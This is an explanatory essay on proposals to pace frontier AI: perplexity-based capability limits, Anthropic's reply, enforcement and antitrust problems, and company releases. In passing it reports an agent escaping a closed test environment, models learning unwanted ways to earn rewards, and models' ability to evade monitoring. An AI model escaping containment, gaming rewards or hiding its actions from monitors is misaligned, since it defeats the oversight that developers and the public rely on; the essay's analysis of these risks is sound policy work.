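*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes the post's two principles in full. One is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The other is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before it passes each successive threshold of capability. Under both principles, companies would agree on a limit, build up to it, and stop until they could show adequate safeguards, then repeat the process with the next limit.

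In a statement on X that accompanied the post, Altman wrote that limits can rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow", according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). For the first threshold, he and Brockman proposed a more practical condition based on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

The condition about human capabilities is hard to define because people who work with AI can already do things they couldn't do alone. If that counts as growth in human capability, each new model would help justify a higher limit for the next, and the limit might never hold anybody back. If it doesn't, the condition would hardly ever matter, since people without AI change very slowly.

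Altman and Brockman want limits even for AI that does what its developers intend. In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) quotes them as writing that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", however well aligned it is. Their position goes further than Lehane's programme, which concerns models that break rules or cause harm. It also covers part of the worry about gradual disempowerment, which doesn't depend on any system malfunctioning.

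Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every frontier company should be willing to make the same commitment. They argued for shared rules for all of them because cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. As evidence, they said OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". The company had stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed test environment.

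As Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen to one that didn't. In 2023 the same two men had at least proposed an inspectorate. They also left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, without describing how society would do so.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, called the post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This seems a little harsh, because the post publicly commits its authors to the idea that even aligned AI can be too capable, which most companies would avoid saying about their main product. But Downes is right that nobody could break the rule as it stands, because it contains no number.

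### How perplexity works

The number would come from perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which Pachocki had put forward on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. He proposed that developers commit not to cross limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Altman called Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and hoped that the field would agree to common limits.

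A language model works through a text and, before each token, gives a probability to every token that could come next. To score the model, take the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came. The average of −ln p over all N tokens is the loss, also known as log-perplexity or cross-entropy. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

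Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 0.693 and 1.386, which average 1.040, and the exponential of 1.040 is about 2.83. The model's average uncertainty was therefore equivalent to a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would score 1.

Pachocki also describes a language model's skill at prediction as compression. An ideal code uses one bit to store a token that had a probability of 0.5 and two bits for one that had 0.25, so the four tokens take six bits, and better predictions would make the file smaller. To predict the next line of a proof or program, a model has to learn something about how proofs and programs work, so Pachocki thinks perplexity can be used to learn something about intelligence. Altman and Brockman call it OpenAI's "closest approximation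 of model IQ" in their post.

The score depends heavily on the test text. Source code is usually easier for a model to predict than poetry because it is full of brackets and repeated names. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Private code is a sensible test in one respect, because a model trained on the answers would score well just by reproducing them. But Anthropic can't run its models on OpenAI's private code, so the two companies can't compare scores.

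The way a model divides text into tokens also affects its perplexity. If one model treats "unhappiness" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/8, its perplexity on that word is 8. Another model might split the word into three tokens and give each a probability of 1/2. Its perplexity is then 2, four times lower, even though it gives the whole word the same probability of 1/8.

Dividing by the number of letters instead of tokens fixes this, since both models then need 3 bits for 11 letters. Testing both models on the same text would fix the other problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could create such a text fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, 2026).

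Getting from prediction to action is harder. Perplexity weights every token equally, so a closing bracket matters as much as the one command that decides whether a program works. The test text is also fixed, so after a bad prediction the model is given the correct token and continues from there. An agent that takes a wrong step has to work with the consequences, and its success depends on whether it detects the mistake. A long task requires planning, checking and persistence, and a model could improve a lot at these without getting much better at predicting the next token of someone else's code.

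KIberblick reports that OpenAI scored GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, at a log-perplexity of about 0.99, which is a perplexity of about 2.7 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms. Mowshowitz notes that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later stages of training. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would probably have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed everything else OpenAI released before GPT-5.3, when the scores began to improve again.

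The recent improvement is large, which is presumably why Pachocki raised the subject now. Its exact shape is somewhat uncertain. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that it is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits it had little unseen text to test on. Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the figures may not account for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI's models divide text.

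### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He thanked Pachocki for data that companies rarely share and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. The curve runs from Claude 1 to the latest internal models, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal adds that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after the first stage of its training, but he objected to basing a limit on it.

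His objections come from how developers train a model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and gets rewarded for good results, which teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Loss measures only what the model learned in pretraining.

Kaplan compared the losses of several OpenAI models with Anthropic's internal score for overall capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

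| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The o3 model scores 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than either but scores only 10 points more than GPT-4o. A loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show a smaller rise in scores with little change in loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses and score 130, 133 and 140.

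Anthropic designed the capability score, and Kaplan naturally chose the cases where loss does worst. Even so, 22 points is a large gap to miss. Mowshowitz had also reached much the same conclusion using only OpenAI's data before Kaplan published anything.

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also thinks companies could game the measure by adjusting training so that a model's loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. They could then avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model could be very capable without using the letter Z, but if it gives Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains one.

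A company could do this much less conspicuously by training a model to give one token in every hundred a probability of one in a million. Each of those tokens would add about 13.8 to the total loss instead of the usual 0.9 or so, raising the average loss by about 0.13. That is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5 on OpenAI's scale, and the company might be able to train the quirk away afterwards.

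Auditors could catch many such tricks if they could read the training code and data, and could retrain a model briefly to bring out any ability its developer had hidden. Some cases would still be hard to judge, because a company might have good reasons to change how its models divide text, or to train them to predict several tokens at once, even though these changes also distort the score. Larsen and colleagues expect that people would notice the worst gaming and could then amend the standard. Their answer relies on a competent outside judge, and they point out that Pachocki didn't name one.

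Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. A model rewarded for results can learn to get them in ways its developers didn't want. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of practice tasks, called reinforcement learning environments. According to 凤凰网, the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a limit meant to allow time for safety work could make the next models less safe.

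OpenAI does not appear to have answered Kaplan publicly in the days after his post, but Pachocki had already conceded some of this. Larsen and colleagues list four weaknesses that Pachocki named himself. Scores are hard to compare between companies, they reveal little about specific dangers, they leave out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. The minimum is unknown because some text is unpredictable however clever the reader is. If models are already close to it, a tiny drop in loss could represent a big gain in ability.

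Pachocki proposed "perplexity and other measurements", so Kaplan's figures are mainly evidence against a limit that uses perplexity alone. The two chief scientists disagree less than the headlines suggested. Both want shared measures, and both accept that loss doesn't capture what happens in reinforcement learning. But Kaplan gives much more weight to how companies would respond to a limit.

### What companies could do while a limit holds

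Larsen and colleagues point out that a perplexity limit, even if every company obeyed it, would stop companies from training better models but not from discovering better ways to train them. If researchers kept making such discoveries for a year under the limit, a company could apply them all almost at once when the limit lifted or when it broke the limit. Somebody could also steal or leak the discoveries in the meantime.

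Those improvements could accumulate quickly. Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Larsen and his co-authors also think it plausible that reinforcement learning could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. That AI researcher could then probably help build even smarter systems without crossing the perplexity limit.

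Larsen and colleagues support Pachocki's proposed limit anyway, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. The delay would give people time to work on safety, and faster progress later would do net harm only if it outweighed the time gained. Companies that accepted one real limit might also find it easier to accept others, starting with a limit on research into better training methods. But Larsen and colleagues consider the proposal weaker than other ways to slow AI down.

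### Rival yardsticks

Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He thinks these could also support Amodei's proposed waiting period for new models. The ability to evade monitoring fits Altman and Brockman's plan best, because they wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Perplexity doesn't measure this, since a model that predicts text less well than another may still be better at hiding what it is doing.

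Outsiders can already estimate overall capability without a company's help. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index based on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. It also combines the index with data on computing power to estimate how much progress comes from bigger training runs and how much from better software. But benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Lorica notes that many have become obsolete, while loss has remained useful.

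The speed of AI research comes closest to what worries both companies. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the company publish how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also planned to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. OpenAI's proposals of 22 and 30 November include no such arrangement, although the company had announced outside researchers of its own in the week of DealBook.

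Secrecy limited an early attempt at such an assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the group's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki had the same concern about his perplexity scores, which reveal to competitors where OpenAI stands, but he decided to publish them anyway because he considered shared safety measures urgent enough to justify it.

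Even METR, which had access, could not settle everything. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very unsure how to put it together. A limit based on research speed would require rival companies to agree on how to interpret evidence like this, even though many of them would lose money if they had to stop.

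## Could rival AI companies keep an agreement to hold back?

For a few days in September 2026, it looked as if the biggest AI companies might agree to slow down, even though they had not agreed how to measure progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of four of them endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other on Saturday 12 September. Anthropic's Dario Amodei went first, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at half past twelve. That evening Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

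On 15 September, International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) described private discussions between companies about creating a new safety body. A day later, Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, cited a Bloomberg report on a briefing in Washington, where Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks.

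Nobody announced a promise to build more slowly, which would have gone much further than joint safety work. Berkowitz pointed out at the time that the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" meant. They did take some smaller steps. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Two months later, Altman and Brockman were still asking their rivals to accept a limit.

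In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

### What an inspector could see

Each company in an agreement needs a way to check whether the others are keeping it. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment they need are visible in satellite images. Chip makers also know roughly how many chips they have sold and to whom. An outsider can use this information to estimate the largest training run a company could manage.

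It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* describes the size of the infrastructure as an obstacle to monitoring a slowdown. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model, running experiments or answering customers' questions.

Released models are easy to check because anyone can buy access and test them. But a company can use a model internally for months before selling it. In September, Axios reported that an unreleased OpenAI model, more powerful than the newly launched GPT-6 Astra, had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Outsiders knew what that model could do because OpenAI chose to tell them.

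Improved methods are the hardest to detect. A better training method may be only a few pages of code tested on a small number of chips, and it lets a company get a stronger model from the same computing power. If such improvements doubled efficiency every year, a company could obey a fixed cap on computing power and still double the effective size of its training runs every year.

Amodei's solution is to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks.

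The comparison is good, except that bank supervisors have legal powers and Anthropic's evaluators are there because Anthropic invited them. Anthropic also removed much of the evidence from METR's October assessment before publishing it. Rivals may not need that evidence, though. For an agreement to work, they mainly need someone trustworthy to tell them whether Anthropic has stayed within the limit, and an evaluator could do that without revealing how Anthropic's models work. The limit would have to be clear enough for the evaluator to give a definite answer.

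Evaluators would also need to be present all the time. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites METR's finding that the length of software task AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, that length would nearly triple in six months, so an inspector who visited twice a year could arrive far too late.

### How large a penalty would have to be

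In the two-company example, hurrying gains a company 14.4 whatever its rival does. Suppose the two companies have agreed to be careful, and an inspector catches a breach with probability q and imposes a penalty P. Breaking the agreement then costs q × P on average, so it stops paying once

q × P > 14.4

A penalty of 40 deters a company from breaking the agreement only if the chance of detection is above 36%, since 14.4/40 = 0.36. With a penalty below 14.4, even certain detection would not be enough.

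Inspectors can also accuse a company that has done nothing wrong. If that happens with probability f, a careful company pays f × P on average, and only the difference between the two chances deters anyone:

(q − f) × P > 14.4

| Penalty | Detection chance needed, no false alarms | Detection chance needed, 10% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 96% | impossible |
| 20 | 72% | 82% |
| 40 | 36% | 46% |
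| 100 | 14.4% | 24.4% |

If the penalty were too large, careful companies would refuse to sign, because false alarms would sometimes penalize them too. With 10% false alarms, a penalty of 40 lowers a careful company's average payoff by 4, from 57 to 53, which is still better than the 45 it would get from a race. A penalty of 150 would lower it by 15, to 42, which is worse than racing.

If a company breaks the agreement and gains a lead that nobody can close, it can pay a fine out of its profits. Inspectors would do better to catch the breach early and have somebody stop the training run, because the company would then lose most of what it hoped to gain.

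### Why antitrust law gets in the way

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, which lawyers call the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering the justification. As Felstead explains, a joint pause is in form a promise by competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might condemn it in the same way.

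Safety may not work as a defence. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that judges might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and lawsuits by state attorneys general.

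The legal risk depends on how companies design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A contract between the companies would be far riskier. Felstead considers it more defensible for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

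This makes it hard to write a pact that is both legal and effective. Inspections, duties to notify rivals and penalties for cheating could push q × P above 14.4, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

Within days of the chief executives' statements, an antitrust lawsuit accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 21 September 2026). The plaintiffs would have to prove an agreement, and four executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of one. Still, the complaint shows why a company might avoid putting anything in writing.

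AI companies had worried for some time that working with competitors would attract antitrust regulators. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes real concern about this inside the companies and quotes Anthropic asking regulators for guidance. Companies later asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want to keep smaller competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the companies' sincerity.

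Congress had come closer to helping. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that, earlier in the year, senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill.

Most antitrust specialists seem to want something less than an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked a panel of them, and the most common answer was that existing law can handle genuine safety cooperation but guidance would help. One panelist said industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. The panel's suggestions included business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would not stop a private lawsuit like the one in September.

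Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection. This is reassuring for shared research and testing, but a speed limit is the kind of cooperation that most resembles an agreement to restrict output.

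Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires every frontier developer to stop at specified capability thresholds. A company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. He considers this the least likely solution in the near term.

### What one company can do alone

A company that slows down on its own doesn't need an antitrust exemption. In September Altman said OpenAI didn't have to wait for legislation or an antitrust waiver before working on safety, according to ABC News. David Sacks, a former Trump official, effectively dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't slow down, he wrote, everybody would know their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit them.

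On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic was taking two measures on its own (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Axios). The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He says no incident prompted the delay, and he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

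The other measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend.

These measures would gain surprisingly little time, according to the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. They run a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research, with and without a given policy, and compare when AI reaches certain milestones. The results vary widely, so they report the median. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

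A six-week delay can end up postponing the most dangerous models by only a few days because, as with a perplexity limit, research into better training methods can continue. The delay may still be worthwhile because it gives Anthropic six more weeks to protect the model from theft.

The waiting period does more, because it applies again to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence. The estimates are:

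| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

In his figures for the longer wait, Lifland assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Gould and Bostock explain that even a long wait has a limited effect because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

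The mathematician Olle Häggström was much harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) likens the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near a cliff in thick fog. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate Anthropic from the critical point. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days of delay only if research stopped completely during each one.

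A delay at Anthropic also would not stop OpenAI from reaching the same milestones on its original schedule. Felstead recalls that Anthropic conceded earlier in the year that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation it wanted. The two-company example is a little more encouraging, since one company's caution reduces the risk of disaster from 25% to 15%, but that company's own payoff drops from 45 to 30.6.

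In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for going first on the grounds that others will follow, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In the terms of the example, a company that hurries loses engineers and customers. If they are worth more than 14.4 to the company, it does better to be cautious even without an agreement.

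OpenAI's response to the evaluators supports him, since Altman promised within days to copy Anthropic. But accepting evaluators is a small sacrifice compared with losing weeks of training, so this is only weak evidence that rivals would copy a delay. Anthropic may be giving up more than the delay suggests. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, noted that Amodei's essay also describes moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

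### Companies that haven't signed

Even a perfect agreement between American companies would be limited by how closely others follow them. Amodei says the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores to calculate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind leading models in cybersecurity. Neither comparison includes the stronger models that American companies keep to themselves, so the real lead is probably somewhat longer.

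Suppose American companies have a six-month lead and Chinese developers keep going at full speed. If the American companies stopped completely, their rivals would catch up in six months. If they worked at half speed, they would lose half a month of their lead every month, so it would last a year, during which they would make six months of progress. Either way, an American agreement could delay a given capability by at most six months before a Chinese developer got there first. With Raschka's figure, the maximum delay would be three months.

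Amodei accepts this limit. He wrote in September that slowing by more than the American lead would let projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead. But he also hoped for "an extra year or two" to work on alignment, and a lead of 3 to 12 months would allow one year at most. The followers might slow down too if they depend heavily on the leaders' ideas. Otherwise, a two-year delay would require China to take part.

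Lifland thinks Amodei underestimates the need for a slowdown, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

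Amodei sees room for some agreement with China. He thinks the easiest kind would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. But AI would be harder to inspect than missiles, which are physical objects that both sides know how to count. In his November essay he also welcomed a hotline that the White House had set up with China for reporting AI incidents, which could at least give the two governments some practice at cooperating.

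### Would governments enforce a limit?

A government could solve several of these problems by making inspection compulsory, imposing penalties that companies can't negotiate away, and writing the limit into law, which would remove the antitrust risk. Amodei wants government to be able to block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside the company, through a well-defined process. Lifland agrees, though he expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of measuring a model's risks is still poor.

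The Trump administration has shown little interest in doing this. Its accord is voluntary, and it treats a slowdown as an advantage for China. On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

Congress may be more willing. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely. Some Republicans want it too. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. But any bill needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

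Hawley has also proposed making companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, which puts him at odds with the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Liability would give companies a reason to be careful even without an agreement, but it works best for harm they can afford to pay for. In the two-company example, a company would have to face liability of 144 for caution to be its better choice, and a court could not collect that much from a company worth 100.

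The European Union already has some of the necessary powers. Since August, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The fine looks small compared with the gain from cheating. If winning the race is worth a year's turnover, or 100 in the example, the largest percentage fine is worth 3. Losing European customers could cost a company far more. But the EU's AI Act doesn't limit how capable a model can be, so the Commission could punish a company that broke a pact only if the company had also broken the Act.

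### The best case for an agreement

The strongest reason to think an agreement could last is that the companies would be making the same choice again and again. The earlier calculation treats the race as a single event, but frontier companies release new models every few months. Suppose both companies stay careful until one of them cheats, and both hurry from then on. The cheat gains 14.4 at once and then loses 12 in every later round, because it gets 45 instead of 57. If each round has a probability δ of being followed by another, it can expect δ/(1 − δ) further rounds. Cheating doesn't pay when

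12 × δ/(1 − δ) > 14.4

which is true when δ is above about 55%. No court or inspector has to impose a penalty, because the rival's response is the penalty. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a disaster ends the game, which would make cheating even less attractive.

An agreement to hold back can work only if companies eventually notice cheating, and they probably would. A company that breaks a limit usually wants to sell the result, and its rivals can test the model the day it comes out. There are also few companies to watch. Six signed the White House accord, and one of them, Nvidia, is mainly a chip maker.

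Employees could expose a breach much sooner. Suppose 50 people at a company know about it and each has a 1% chance of telling somebody outside. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, which is more than the 36% needed with a penalty of 40. Some staff are willing to speak. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly", and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him, according to Axios. Employees would be less likely to expose a secret improvement in training methods. If only five people know about it, the chance falls to about 5%.

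A modest limit would also be easier to keep than a pause. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety. A company would then have less to gain from cheating, so weaker inspections and smaller penalties would be enough to deter it. If hurrying gained only 5 instead of 14.4, a penalty of 40 would offset that gain if the chance of detection were 12.5%.

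A limited agreement between a few American companies seems achievable, especially if evaluators are already working inside them and the government at least promises not to sue. It would be much less reliable close to superintelligence. A company that believes its next model will settle the race expects no later rounds, so the weight it gives to them, δ, is close to zero, and its rivals' threat to speed up wouldn't deter it. Someone outside the race would then have to be able to stop the training run.

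## How does the warning fit OpenAI's own race to build stronger models?

Without a binding agreement, each frontier company still decides for itself how fast to build stronger models. OpenAI's decisions in the second half of 2026 are hard to explain as a single policy. It released two flagship models in eleven weeks and matched a price cut by Anthropic, but it also stopped some of its training and disclosed an embarrassing breach.

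### Releases and prices

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic was charging the same for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at 20% less than GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*). Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and cut its own prices by 20%, to $8 and $40.

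OpenAI also chose to compare its results with Anthropic's. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2, at 5% of the cost, on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. On a set of legal assignments, OpenAI reported more than twice Fable's pass rate at about a sixth of the cost. It added that Fable's score on the first test excludes nine tasks in which a fallback model was used.

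A model's abilities matter more than its price. Low prices don't make a model more dangerous, and companies could keep undercutting each other on price under the kind of ceiling Altman wants. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement. Anyone who pays, including OpenAI's competitors, can use it for AI research, so the release could speed up the whole field.

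Altman called for "more caution, not less caution" the next morning. The timing looks awkward, but it doesn't show that OpenAI skipped any tests. The company also accepted some commercial cost by making the new models less useful to some paying customers. Newsroom America reports that the models came with tighter cybersecurity safeguards, which OpenAI said would also block some legitimate security testing.

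### Why OpenAI wants so much computing power

Brockman described OpenAI's strategy in June at a conference run by the newsletter Big Technology. He suggested that if models keep improving quickly and the frontier companies stay roughly level, the company with the most computing power will win in the end, according to the newsletter's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. Companies with equally good models differ mainly in how many customers they can serve and how much work they can do for each. Brockman estimated that 10 to 20 million people were using AI agents, compared with about a billion using ChatGPT. Bringing agents to all ChatGPT users would mean 50 to 100 times as many agent users.

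Much of this computing power would serve customers, so buying it is weak evidence of a race to build stronger models. But the same chips can also train the next model or run experiments. And a company that has spent tens of billions of dollars on data centres needs them to earn money, which makes it harder to slow down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called OpenAI's spending "YOLOing", slang for a reckless gamble.

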